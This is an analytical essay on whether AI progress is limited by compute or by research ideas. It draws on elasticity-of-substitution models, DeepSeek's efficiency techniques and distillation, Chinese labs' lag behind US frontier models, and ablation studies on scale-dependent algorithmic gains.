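# Is AI progress limited by compute or by ideas? The evidence that could tell

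## What it would mean for AI progress to be limited by compute or by ideas

AI systems have improved because developers have trained them with more computing power, or "compute", and because researchers have found better ways to use it. The second kind of gain, called software progress, covers better algorithms, data and training methods, and anything else that gets a more capable or cheaper system out of the same chips. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), estimated that the efficiency of AI software doubles about every six months, so six months later the same job needs half the computing power.

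Software progress depends on research labour and research compute. Research labour is the work of thinking of a change, turning it into working code and making sense of the results, whether a person or an AI system does it. Research compute is the computing power used to test changes, since thinking alone rarely settles whether a change helps. It is separate from training compute, which is used for the final training of a model that a company releases or uses.

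Whether research labour or compute for experiments is scarcer matters more now that AI systems supply research labour. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, report that AI systems write most of the code inside the companies that build them, and expect them to do most AI research and development within a few years. If a shortage of labour has been holding progress back, that new supply could speed it up enormously without any more chips. If the shortage has been in compute for experiments, most of the new labour will go unused until more chips are available.

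### Software engineering or experimental science

A programmer can test a change to a web page in seconds for almost nothing. Thinking takes most of the time, so a second programmer of equal skill nearly doubles the output. A drug company's chemists, by contrast, can propose far more molecules than its clinics can test, so hiring more chemists mostly adds to the backlog of untested molecules.

Some AI research is ordinary software engineering, such as looking for a bug in training code. Testing whether a new network design still helps in a frontier model, one of the largest and most capable of its day, is much more like running a clinical trial.

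In Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Davidson sets out the case that compute limits AI progress, though he does not accept it overall. Machine learning is empirical, the sceptic argues, so researchers have to run experiments. They can use their chips more cleverly up to a point, after which extra researchers add nothing. The easy discoveries also come first, so each new one takes more experiments than the last, and progress slows if the stock of chips is fixed.

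Davidson answers that abundant labour would reduce the compute each experiment needs. Researchers with time to spare could catch design flaws before a run starts, stop failing runs early and learn more from small models. Eth and Davidson note that OpenAI predicted some of GPT-4's properties from models that had used less than a thousandth of its compute. Every gain in software efficiency also reduces the compute needed for the next experiment.

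*The case for multi-decade AI timelines* (Erdil, 2025) leans the other way. Ege Erdil expects experimental compute and data to become the binding limits if labs scale up thinking by many orders of magnitude without scaling up the other inputs. He also suspects that most important software innovations work only at large scale. If so, small experiments would miss them. Tamay Besiroglu worked on forecasts with Erdil at the research institute Epoch AI before the two founded the company Mechanize. In *AGI is still 30 years away*, he told Dwarkesh Patel that talking about an intelligence explosion is like calling the Industrial Revolution a "horsepower explosion". Horsepower did grow, but so did transport, finance, farming and cities, and economic growth needed all of them.

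*Lossy self-improvement* (Nathan Lambert, 2026) fits neither camp well. Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, thinks AI systems will become central to building their successors but still expects progress to look closer to linear than exponential. He attributes this more to friction than to a shortage of chips. In his account, agents are good at lowering one number, such as a model's error on a test set, whereas the best researchers get many ideas to work together in one system. Adding agents and compute therefore brings more repetition and waste.

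### Why the answer matters

The question matters most because it bears on whether a software-driven intelligence explosion is possible. In such an explosion, AI systems would improve AI software, the improved systems would do the next round of research faster, and years of progress would fit into months or less with a fixed stock of chips. Chan and colleagues single out software because a better model can be used for further research immediately, while better hardware usually has to wait years for factories and construction.

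The answer also matters for governing AI. Forethought notes that most governance proposals rely on hardware, with regulators tracking chips or requiring safety tests above some amount of training compute. If research needs ever more chips, this approach remains useful, since a sudden acceleration would require a hardware build-out that outsiders could see. If it doesn't, the acceleration could happen inside existing data centres.

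The two sides argue differently, but their probabilities are surprisingly close. Davidson puts a 10–40% chance on effective training compute (training compute multiplied by software efficiency) rising at least 100,000-fold in under a year without more hardware. Erdil gives about 10% to a different event, a tenfold acceleration of algorithmic progress that lasts at least a few consecutive months in the next decade while compute stocks no more than double. Erdil also calls the arguments against such an event "not very strong". Both lean toward a view without being certain of it, so evidence could change their minds.

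### Which compute, and which ideas

"Compute is the bottleneck" can mean that the final training run needs more chips. A lab with a fixed budget of training compute can then improve its models only as fast as its software improves, however many experiments it runs. The length of training runs could also slow progress. Chan and colleagues note that frontier runs can take three months or more, and a fast research loop would have to wait for each one. Eth and Davidson think labs could shorten runs by making them smaller. If software became 30 times more efficient, a lab could make its next run a third as long and still put ten times as much effective compute into it.

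The limit on experiments is the more contested one, because it directly affects how much extra researchers would help. AI systems that do research complicate it further, since they also run on chips. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) separates this inference compute, which runs finished models, from training and experimental compute. The paper's simulations produce an intelligence explosion in 49% of draws. That figure is easy to misread, because the model covers only how well AI labour replaces human labour and leaves out the possibility that experiments run short.

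The word "ideas" is at least as ambiguous. Research labour includes both implementation (turning a chosen idea into code, getting the experiment to run and fixing it when it breaks) and judgement (finding ideas, picking which to test and reading the results correctly). Better judgement can substitute for compute in a way that faster implementation cannot. Suppose coding takes up 40% of the time a project needs and AI cuts that to nothing. The project finishes about 1.7 times sooner but uses as much compute as before, so a lab whose chips were already busy gains little. Now suppose better judgement raises the share of experiments that pay off from one in ten to one in five. The lab then makes twice as many discoveries with the same chips.

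Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* argues that if experiments are the bottleneck and digital researchers' ideas are no better than those of the best human, a lab should run no digital researchers at all, because each one occupies chips that could have run an experiment. That is too strong for real labs, which have plenty of work to do besides coming up with ideas, but it identifies predicting which experiments will succeed as the ability that would loosen a compute limit.

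Having more researchers may not make up for a lack of research ability. Tadepalli objects to the standard growth model because it implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. The same doubt applies to running many copies of an AI system that is a mediocre researcher.

An input can also become a bottleneck later. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) lists human labour, experimental compute, inference compute, training compute and data as possible bottlenecks, and stresses that any of them may tighten as the others become plentiful. In one of its examples, a system's running cost is the sum of the costs of two processes, only one of which AI can improve. If the two start out equally expensive, making the first one free halves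 the total, and AI can reduce it no further. The trend looks excellent until that limit is reached. Someone can therefore consistently hold that research was short of labour in 2024 and will be short of chips once labour is abundant, and evidence from 2024 alone could not refute that view.

### The production function and σ

Economists have a standard way of describing how far one input can replace another. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, apply it to AI labs:

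$$F(K,L)=\left[\gamma K^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}+(1-\gamma)L^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}\right]^{\frac{\sigma}{\sigma-1}}$$

Here $K$ is research compute, $L$ is research labour, and $F$ is the effective research effort they produce together. The weight $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, sets how much compute counts relative to labour. The elasticity of substitution, $\sigma$, is high when a lab can easily swap compute for labour or labour for compute. If wages rise by 1% relative to the price of compute, a lab that wants to keep its costs down will raise its compute per researcher by $\sigma$ per cent.

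At $\sigma=0$ neither input can replace the other, so extra researchers without extra chips are useless. Between 0 and 1 the inputs are complements. More labour helps, but effort cannot exceed $\gamma^{\sigma/(\sigma-1)}K$. At 1 the formula becomes $K^{\gamma}L^{1-\gamma}$, which economists call Cobb-Douglas. Effort then has no ceiling, though each further gain takes more labour than the last. Above 1 the inputs are substitutes.

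The table shows how much faster research goes as labour grows in a lab with fixed compute, where $K$ and $L$ both start at 1 and have equal weight.

| σ | 2 times the labour | 10 times | 100 times | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1x | 1x | 1x | 1x |
| 0.71 | 1.4x | 2.4x | 3.9x | 5.7x |
| 0.83 | 1.4x | 2.8x | 6x | 32x |
| 1 | 1.4x | 3.2x | 10x | no ceiling |
| 2.58 | 1.5x | 4.6x | 35x | no ceiling |

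The value 0.71 matches an estimate for American manufacturing that Epoch AI has used to argue for a strong bottleneck. With $\sigma$ at 0.83, the ceiling is 32, which Forethought rounds to about 30. Whitfill and Wu estimated $\sigma$ at 2.58 from data on four AI labs, but got a value close to zero from the same data when they counted compute differently.

Davidson, the best-known critic of the compute bottleneck, favours a range from 0.83 to just under 1, which means he thinks a ceiling probably exists. The disagreement is over how high it is, and a ceiling of 32 would limit progress much less than a ceiling of 6.

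For the four values of $\sigma$ above zero in the table, doubling the labour makes research 1.4 to 1.5 times as fast, and no survey or productivity study could detect that difference. At ten times the labour, the four speed-ups are still within a factor of two of each other. They differ clearly only at around a hundred times the labour, where they range from 3.9x to 35x.

The speed-up also depends on the weights given to compute and labour, which makes $\sigma$ even harder to infer. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) puts compute's share of research spending at roughly two thirds. With that weight and $\sigma=1$, ten times the labour gives only a 2.2x speed-up, less than the equally weighted lab gets at $\sigma=0.83$. The lab at $\sigma=1$ has no ceiling on its gains, but it stays behind the lab at 0.83, which does, until labour has grown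 more than a thousandfold. One measured speed-up therefore cannot determine $\sigma$. That takes a series of measurements over a wide range of labour, to show whether the gains are levelling off.

There are good reasons not to rely too heavily on the formula. Davidson points out that estimates of $\sigma$ from other industries often come from data in which the ratio of labour to capital varied only about twofold, while an intelligence explosion would change it by orders of magnitude. Those estimates also measure the effect of adding workers, not of making them smarter or faster. Long-run estimates are higher than short-run ones because firms tend to find new ways of working when one input becomes cheap. Cunningham and colleagues doubt that anyone knows the true shape of the function.

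It is unclear what $K$ should count. If progress depends on trials close to the size of a frontier model, the relevant input is the number of such trials a lab can run, and that number stays flat when research compute and the size of frontier models grow at the same rate. Whitfill and Wu note that more efficient software would not raise it either, because it makes the compute for trials and for final training go further by the same proportion. Davidson replies that the world's capacity for near-frontier trials has shrunk over the past ten years without a slowdown in algorithmic progress. This counts against the strictest version of the claim, but such trials could still matter, since growth in research labour over the same years could have masked the effect of the decline.

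### From a speed-up to an explosion

Faster research does not necessarily lead to an explosion. Eth and Davidson illustrate this with a toy model in which one automated researcher writes one paper a month and the first doubling of software efficiency takes two papers, or two months. The same chips can then run two researchers. If the second doubling takes three papers, they finish it in a month and a half, and the pace keeps rising. If it takes six, they need three months, and progress gradually slows.

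Researchers summarise this race with a number, $r$, which is how many times software doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort. If $r$ is above 1, progress accelerates. Chan and colleagues cite central estimates from Ho and Whitfill of 1.2 to 1.9 across three fields of AI, with very wide uncertainty. But the simplest models assume that research labour alone drives progress, and Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* warns that they overstate the case for acceleration if experiments matter too. Ho and Whitfill calculate that with $\sigma=1$ and a two-thirds weight on compute, labour carries only a third of the effect, and all their central estimates fall below 1. The need for compute can therefore prevent an explosion without putting a ceiling on progress.

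The condition is even stricter when $\sigma$ is below 1. Whitfill and Wu show that runaway growth then requires each discovery to make later ones so much easier that even a human team of constant size would set off an explosion, which they find fairly implausible. But their result is about long-run growth, and research that ran 20 times faster before hitting its ceiling would still be a problem for regulators. Davidson similarly argues that values of $\sigma$ between 0.83 and 1 lead to much the same early acceleration, with differences appearing later. Even so, with equal weights and a thousand times the labour, the speed-up is about 10x at the bottom of that range and 32x at the top.

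### What would count as evidence

An observation is discriminating when it is clearly more likely under one view, compute-bound or idea-bound, than under the other. Suppose someone starts out thinking the two views are equally likely. A finding that has a 60% chance under one view and a 50% chance under the other moves the odds only to 6 to 5, which hardly justifies the effort of collecting it. If the chances are 60% and 5%, the odds become 12 to 1.

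Much of the evidence people cite in this debate is weak, mainly because labour and compute have grown together. Ho and Whitfill's figures for OpenAI after the release of ChatGPT in late 2022 imply that its spending on compute rose about 3.7-fold a year and its staff about 2.3-fold. Either view would predict fast software progress over those years. Chan and colleagues add that estimates of $r$ from such a period are probably too high, because they attribute to researchers gains that growing compute made possible.

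To judge any case, we therefore need to know what each view predicted, what happened, and what else could have caused that result. Other possible causes weaken the evidence most. Suppose a lab automates nearly all its coding and its research goes only 1.5 times faster. The bottleneck could be compute, if the chips were already busy, or research judgement, if the new AI workers had none. To tell which, we would need to know which kind of labour had grown and whether compute had stayed fixed. A sustained 30-fold speed-up on an unchanged stock of research chips would be much harder to reconcile with a compute bottleneck, because it is far above the 5.7-fold ceiling that the manufacturing estimate implies, but nobody has reported one. The next best evidence comes from a lab that already has strong researchers but far fewer chips than its rivals.

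## DeepSeek and other labs that work with a tenth of the compute

DeepSeek is a Chinese AI company that grew out of Liang Wenfeng's hedge fund, High-Flyer. In January 2025 it released R1, a model that reasons at length before it answers, and on some benchmarks R1 came close to OpenAI's o1. In Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anson Ho gives R1's training compute as about 4×10²⁴ operations and offers a "speculative guesstimate" of 4×10²⁵ for o1.

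Many people concluded that if a lab can nearly match the leader with a tenth of the compute, ideas must matter more than chips, and a lab with a vast supply of AI researchers could keep improving without buying more chips. That follows only if the saving came from DeepSeek's own ideas and DeepSeek found those ideas without running many experiments.

### What DeepSeek's techniques save

DeepSeek's largest saving in training comes from its mixture-of-experts design. In an ordinary "dense" language model, every parameter helps process every token (a word or piece of a word). A mixture-of-experts model divides much of each layer into small separate networks, called experts, and picks a few of them for each token. DeepSeek-V3, the base model for R1, has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion per token. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) puts the model's training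 computation at about 250 billion operations per token, compared with 2,448 billion for Meta's dense Llama 3.1, which has 405 billion parameters.

A fairer comparison gives a smaller saving. *DeepSeekMoE* (2024) compares a mixture-of-experts model with a dense one trained on the same two trillion tokens. The mixture-of-experts model roughly matched the dense one with about 40% of the computation, although it did worse on C-Eval, a Chinese exam benchmark. Google had already used the basic design in a system called GShard. DeepSeek's contribution was to make the experts smaller and more numerous and to have a few of them process every token. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) adds a new way to spread work evenly among the experts, which lowers an expert's selection score whenever that expert gets too much work. Earlier models relied on a penalty during training, which could make the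 model worse.

Multi-head latent attention saves memory when a model is running. To produce its next token, a language model looks back at all the earlier ones, and it stores two sets of vectors for each of them, called keys and values, so as not to compute them again. This cache grows with the length of the text, and reading it can take longer than the arithmetic. DeepSeek compresses it:

$$c_t=W^{D}h_t,\qquad k_t=W^{K}c_t,\qquad v_t=W^{V}c_t$$

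Here $h_t$ is the model's internal vector for token $t$, and $c_t$ is a much shorter one. The model stores only $c_t$ and a small vector for the token's position, and uses the learned matrices $W^K$ and $W^V$ to recover the keys $k_t$ and values $v_t$. V3 needs about 70 kilobytes per token, while Llama 3.1 405B needs 516 and Alibaba's much smaller Qwen-2.5 72B needs 327. Long answers therefore take less memory, which is very useful for a reasoning model. The method does little to reduce the computation in pre-training, the first stage of training, which took 96% of V3's GPU hours.

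DeepSeek's third technique, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), makes reinforcement learning cheaper. In reinforcement learning a model attempts problems, and training strengthens whatever earned a reward. The standard algorithm, PPO, trains a second model of similar size to predict how much reward to expect, so that it can tell whether an attempt went better or worse than that. GRPO, which DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), drops the second model. It collects several answers to the same question and compares each with the rest of the group:

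$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

The reward for answer $i$ is $r_i$, and $A_i$ determines how strongly training encourages or discourages that answer. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) compares PPO and GRPO on a mathematics benchmark, using a small model. PPO did considerably worse than GRPO at a common default setting but nearly matched it after careful tuning. GRPO removes the need for a second model and for some tuning runs, but the comparison gives little reason to think it makes a model reason better.

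These gains are real, and DeepSeek found them with far fewer chips than the leading labs had. But the only clean measurement of a training saving is 2.5-fold, and much of that comes from the general idea of mixture-of-experts. The other two techniques save different things, so we can't multiply the three to get a tenfold saving.

### What the tenfold figure leaves out

Ho's figure for o1 assumes that OpenAI built it on GPT-4o and spent comparatively little compute on the later stages. So the tenfold gap is mostly between GPT-4o and V3, which came out about seven months later. If software efficiency doubles every six months, as Forethought estimates, developers who only kept up with the field should need less than half the compute after seven months, which leaves a four- to fivefold advantage to explain.

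The widely quoted costs cover even less of DeepSeek's spending. DeepSeek says V3 took 2.788 million GPU hours to train, or $5.576 million at a rental price of $2 an hour, excluding earlier research and test runs. According to *500亿，梁文锋“不学”任正非了* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site 虎嗅, training R1 cost about $294,000 on top of the cost of V3. DeepSeek had also first tried the method on a 30-billion-parameter model.

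The same article puts the cost of a single round of training for V4, DeepSeek's 2026 model, at more than $500 million. By the usual rule of thumb (six operations per active parameter per token), the larger version of V4 took about 10²⁵ operations, or three times as many as V3. At V3's prices, that would cost about $16 million. Either the $500 million figure covers much more than the final run, or it is wrong.

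The excluded experiments are the part that matters for whether compute or ideas limit AI progress. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated the share of R&D compute spending that went to such experiments at three companies. Two of them, MiniMax and Zhipu (also called Z.ai), are Chinese developers that disclosed their R&D compute spending when they listed in Hong Kong. Denain and Wu added up the training compute of each company's released models, converted it to dollars and compared it with the company's total R&D compute spending.

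| Company | R&D compute spending over a year | Share for final runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Zhipu | $216 million | 12.3% |

The rest went to experiments, synthetic data and models the companies never released. If DeepSeek's share for final runs was in the same range, the compute spending behind V3 was between $25 million and $58 million. DeepSeek has not published the figure, so nobody can work out how much it discovered per unit of research compute.

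A lab that learns from others which ideas work should need fewer experiments and so spend a larger share of its R&D compute on final training runs. In the table, MiniMax fits that prediction, but its share falls to about 12% without its video models, and Zhipu's share is close to OpenAI's. Even labs with 3 or 4% of OpenAI's budget apparently find it worthwhile to spend most of their R&D compute on something other than the models they release.

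### How far behind the Chinese labs were in 2026

DeepSeek released V4 in April 2026, in a large version called Pro and a cheaper one called Flash. DeepSeek's own tests of the base models, before any training to follow instructions or reason, give a good picture of what efficiency can and can't achieve.

| Base model | Parameters in use / total | MMLU-Pro (academic questions) | MATH | SimpleQA Verified (factual recall) |
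|---|---|---|---|---|
| V3.2 | 37 billion / 671 billion | 65.5 | 60.5 | 28.3 |
| V4-Flash | 13 billion / 284 billion | 68.3 | 57.4 | 30.1 |
| V4-Pro | 49 billion / 1.6 trillion | 73.5 | 64.5 | 55.2 |

DeepSeek's Flash model beats its predecessor, V3.2, on most benchmarks with about a third as many active parameters, which is impressive software progress. On factual recall, however, Flash gains less than two points, while the much larger Pro almost doubles the score. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) also reports that, with a million tokens of context, Pro needs 27% of V3.2's computation per token and a tenth of its cache. DeepSeek estimates that Pro's reasoning trails the best models by three to six months.

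DeepSeek has since slipped down the rankings. In January 2025, R1 was second on the quality index of Artificial Analysis, an independent tester, one point behind o1. By October 2026, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash was 14th on Artificial Analysis's newer index (宋, 2026, *压力给到梁文锋一边了*). That exaggerates the decline, because DeepSeek had not released a new Pro model since April.

Another Chinese company, Moonshot AI, did better with Kimi K3, which it announced in July 2026. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reported that K3 ranked third on the Artificial Analysis index a day after the announcement, behind one model each from Anthropic and OpenAI. K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, nearly twice as many as V4-Pro, so Moonshot can't have closed the gap through efficiency alone.

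The lag has been fairly steady since 2023. Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14, on Epoch AI's capability index, which combines many benchmarks into a single score. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and many of which are Chinese, were an average of four months behind closed ones in the first months of 2026, according to Epoch AI. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported a wider gap in cyber capabilities, with the best open-weight model, Zhipu's GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind.

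Seven months is a larger lag than it sounds for a lab with a tenth of the compute, because the frontier moves quickly. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) mentions growth of four to five times a year in the training compute of frontier models. If software efficiency also doubles every six months, effective compute grows 16- to 20-fold a year. A lab with the same software as the leaders and a tenth of their training compute would then be only nine or ten months behind.

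By the same arithmetic, a seven-month lag corresponds to a five- or sixfold gap in effective compute, so the Chinese labs would need to be about twice as efficient as the leaders. With a four-month lag, they would need to be nearly four times as efficient. These figures are rough, partly because the gap in training compute isn't exactly tenfold, but they make the labs' achievement look less mysterious.

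It is harder to explain how labs with so little research compute keep up with the leaders' software. If compute for experiments limits progress, these labs should fall further behind every year, unless they get their ideas or their models' abilities from somewhere else.

### Copying and distillation

Ho considers three ways a lab could make up for having a tenth of its rivals' compute. It could find better algorithms and data, copy what its rivals have found, or train on the outputs of their models. Only original discoveries give us much evidence about whether compute limits research. A lab that copies an idea benefits from experiments someone else ran, and one that trains on a rival's outputs gains abilities that the rival's compute produced.

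Ho sees no reason to expect labs with less compute to be faster at original research. The leading labs can run more experiments, some innovations help more at larger scale, and the leaders can pay for talent. He estimates that junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, after adjusting for the cost of living. He notes that OpenAI and Google developed modern language models, scaling laws and reasoning models. But this record doesn't show whether the advances came from compute or ideas, because the companies with the most chips also hired many of the best researchers. Ho concedes that the discoveries may not have needed much compute.

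Copying works up to a point. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, within seven months and with little public information. Its version scored about 80% on a measure where the original scored 90%. Several labs also built reasoning models within months of o1, including R1, DeepSeek's most famous model. R1's central idea therefore came from a compute-rich lab, although DeepSeek had to work out for itself how to implement it. Ho doubts that copying can offset a tenfold gap in compute. A new training run takes perhaps three months, during which the leaders make further progress, and they can copy the followers too.

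Distillation, or training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, is the most important complication. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling its Claude models, and Denain and Wu cite Anthropic's figure of over 13 million exchanges for MiniMax alone. Ho estimates MiniMax could have collected about 100 billion tokens this way. DeepSeek needed only about four billion tokens to distil R1 into several of Alibaba's Qwen models.

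That experiment also shows that the benefits are uneven. A Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters kept most of R1's score on the MATH benchmark (83.9% against 97.3%) but not on AIME, a harder competition (28.9% against 79.8%). Someone who looked only at MATH would greatly overestimate how much compute distillation saves. Ho tentatively guesses that distillation reduces the compute needed across a broad range of tasks several-fold, but less than tenfold.

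A lab may distil another lab's model by accident. DeepSeek acknowledges in *DeepSeek-R1* that some of the web pages in V3's training data contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, and that V3 may have learned from them indirectly. It denies deliberately including synthetic data from OpenAI in the last phase of pre-training.

Ho concludes that efficiency probably can't make up for a tenfold gap in compute, though he doesn't rule it out and describes his evidence as limited. His conclusion is about which companies can compete at the frontier, where the size of the final training run matters a great deal. It would hold even if research needed few experiments, so it is weaker evidence for a bottleneck in research compute than it might seem. His analysis does undermine the argument that DeepSeek's success shows the power of ideas, because a several-fold saving from distillation would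 be enough to explain the two- to fourfold advantage that the lag implies.

### Export controls and what the labs' leaders say

American export controls look like a natural experiment because, since October 2022, they have restricted which AI chips Chinese companies can buy while affecting the supply of good Chinese researchers much less. If experiments were the bottleneck, Chinese software progress should have slowed and Chinese labs should have fallen further behind. Their lag has stayed roughly constant, which at first sight suggests that ideas are the bottleneck.

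But the controls did not cut compute as sharply as the experiment would require. High-Flyer had stockpiled GPUs, and other companies have smuggled chips or rented them through the cloud. DeepSeek trained V3 on the H800, which Nvidia made for the Chinese market and which matches the peak speed of the unrestricted H100 but has slower connections between chips. Ho tentatively guesses that the overall compute gap hasn't changed much, and he thinks this is why the capability gap hasn't either. The controls also didn't stop ideas and model outputs from crossing the border.

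The next few years may provide a better test. American companies are building data centres with millions of GPUs, so Ho thinks the compute gap could widen. If Chinese software still kept pace without more copying or distillation, that would be evidence that ideas limit progress more than compute does.

The people who run these labs mostly blame a shortage of chips for their lag. In July 2026 Liang said that China trailed the US by six to 18 months, mainly because it lacked computing power, not talent (Li 2026, *DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng says China trails US AI*). He also said that DeepSeek has enough compute only for models with tens of billions of parameters (TechNews 2026, *DeepSeek 創辦人梁文鋒放話華為一年就可擺脫輝達，美中差距只在算力*). This fits DeepSeek's releases only if he was counting the parameters used for each token. Tang Jie of Zhipu, quoted by Ho, has suggested that the gap between American and Chinese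 AI may be widening.

These leaders know which projects are waiting for chips, so their views deserve some weight. But Liang was speaking to investors, and the company had just raised more than 50 billion yuan (about $7.4 billion), according to 界面新闻's *DeepSeek融资会议实录* (2026). A founder in that position would probably say he had the talent and needed the chips, whether or not it was true. 虎嗅 describes a shortage of talent as well. Rivals had been luring away DeepSeek's core researchers with packages worth tens of millions of yuan, and the company needed outside money partly to offer its researchers equity.

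Liang's remark about model size also concerns training compute, so we can't tell from it how many good ideas DeepSeek failed to test. DeepSeek also needs chips to serve customers. By the company's figures, users of its agent software consumed about 92 trillion tokens on 4 November 2026, nearly three times the number used to pre-train V4-Pro. Much of that was probably old context that takes little compute to process again, but a lab with that many customers may be short of chips for reasons unrelated to research.

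Even a sincere complaint about chips is weak evidence of how well labour can replace compute. A lab with few chips for each researcher will value an extra chip highly at any of the elasticities discussed earlier, whether 0.71 or 2.58. The complaint shows that chips are scarce at that lab today, but we can't infer from it how much more the lab could discover with ten times the researchers.

### Does scarcity produce better ideas?

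DeepSeek may have found efficient methods because a shortage of compute forced it to. Ho thinks such a shortage pushes labs towards risky "moonshots" that could save a lot of compute, while a leader with far larger runs has more to lose from a failed gamble and tends to stick with proven methods. DeepSeek's own account supports this, since Zhao and colleagues describe fitting each design decision in V3 to the limits of the hardware. The engineers trained with 8-bit numbers, which take half the memory of the usual 16-bit ones, and scheduled the work so that chips kept computing while data moved over the H800's slow connections.

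If this is right, it supports the idea-bound view in one respect. Researchers who were short of chips made up for it with better ideas, and a leading lab might do the same if its AI systems made research labour abundant. It would also fit Davidson's point that firms can substitute one input for another more easily once they have had time to adapt.

DeepSeek's efficiency is a poor measure of research productivity in general, because DeepSeek was looking for savings, while richer labs may have put the same effort into new abilities, such as reasoning. It is also a selected example. Many labs had little compute in 2024, and people cite DeepSeek because it did best, so a fair estimate of productivity would include the others.

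### A version of the test that would discriminate

A better test would count only the ideas a compute-poor lab had first. Researchers would train models with and without each idea to find its compute multiplier, which is how many times more training compute a model would need to perform as well without it. They would then divide the lab's total gains by its research compute and compare the result with a leading lab's, leaving out anything either lab had copied or distilled.

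The production function from the previous section can be used to estimate how much research a compute-poor lab should get out of each chip. If the lab has as many researchers as the leader, equally good, but a tenth of the research compute, it has ten times as much labour per chip. The leader would have the same ratio if AI multiplied its research labour tenfold. With equal weights on labour and compute, the poorer lab should get 2.4 times as much research out of each chip as the leader at σ = 0.71, 3.2 times at σ = 1 and 4.6 times at σ = 2.58. If labour can't replace compute at all, the poorer lab should get no more per chip than the leader does.

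So the test could refute the strictest version of the compute bottleneck fairly easily. But to distinguish 0.71 from 1, it would have to measure the two labs' relative output with an error of less than about a third, and differences in the quality of their researchers could easily have a larger effect than that. The labs also differ in staff numbers, which is one reason to look at data that track both compute and staff, such as Whitfill and Wu's figures for four labs, including DeepSeek.

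It is also hard to assign credit for the ideas in DeepSeek's models. Other groups developed Muon, the optimiser that adjusts V4's parameters during training. V4 also uses hyper-connections, a published way of widening the paths between a model's layers, which DeepSeek modified because the original often made training unstable. The leading labs publish much less than DeepSeek, so outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI had something like multi-head latent attention first.

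MiniMax and Zhipu are better candidates for the test than DeepSeek because their filings show how much they spend on R&D compute. Someone would still have to retrain models with and without each of their published techniques, and a leading lab would have to disclose its own discoveries for comparison.

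## Whether past efficiency gains could have been found at small scale

Researchers have already retrained models with and without many of the field's best-known techniques, though only small models. The results are evidence about whether compute limits progress. If an important improvement helps even in a small model, a lab can find it with small runs, and more researchers could find more such improvements without more chips. But a lab may miss an improvement that helps only in large models until it has enough compute for large runs, and in that case compute limits how fast the field progresses.

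An innovation is scale-dependent if its compute multiplier is small in small models and grows with training compute. The most important example is probably the transformer, the network design behind almost all current language models.

### Where a 22,000-fold gain came from

In 2024 Ho and colleagues estimated that better algorithms had cut the training compute needed for a given level of performance by a factor of 22,000 between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to trace that gain to particular innovations. They changed one part of a small transformer at a time, such as its optimiser or its way of encoding word order, and measured how much compute the model then needed to reach the same accuracy. Most changes altered the compute needed by a factor of less than 2.

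Together, all the changes tested, including the move from LSTMs (an older kind of network that reads text one token at a time) to transformers, made training 7.9 times as efficient. Multiplying the separate gains would give 21.7 times, so the improvements partly overlap. Adding published estimates for mixture-of-experts, better data and better ways of dividing text into tokens brings the total to about 76 times, which is still 290 times too small to explain the overall gain.

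To see whether scale could explain the gap, Gundlach and colleagues trained transformers with 1.6 to 29 million parameters and LSTMs of similar size. They then fitted a scaling law, which relates a model's error to its training compute:

$$L-L_{\infty}=A\,C^{-\alpha}$$

Here $L$ is the model's error in predicting text, $L_\infty$ is the part no model can remove, $C$ is training compute and $A$ is a constant. The exponent $\alpha$ was 0.093 for a modern transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM, so the transformer's error falls faster as compute grows. Its compute advantage over the LSTM is proportional to $C^{0.093/0.067-1}$, or about $C^{0.39}$, so it grows about 2.4-fold with each tenfold increase in the transformer's compute. A transformer without the main post-2017 improvements had an exponent of 0.089, which suggests that they help about equally at every scale.

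Extending these lines to the training compute of 2023, about 10²² operations, gives the following account. The shares are logarithmic because the gains multiply.

| Source of the gain | Compute multiplier | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer | 352 | 72% |
| Better balance between model size and data | 3.7 | 16% |
| Mixture-of-experts and the other changes tested | 2.6 | 12% |
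| Total | 3,360 | 100% |

The middle row concerns a mistake about how to use extra compute. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues advised developers to spend most of it on bigger models. Under their rule, a developer with ten times the compute would train a model 5.4 times as large on only 1.9 times as much text. In 2022 "Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models", which introduced the model Chinchilla, found that size and data should grow about equally, by roughly 3.2 times each for the same increase in compute. The error wasted little compute near the scales that Kaplan and colleagues had tested, but more as models grew. Gundlach and colleagues assume that developers followed the first rule and then the second, but it is uncertain whether they did for many models.

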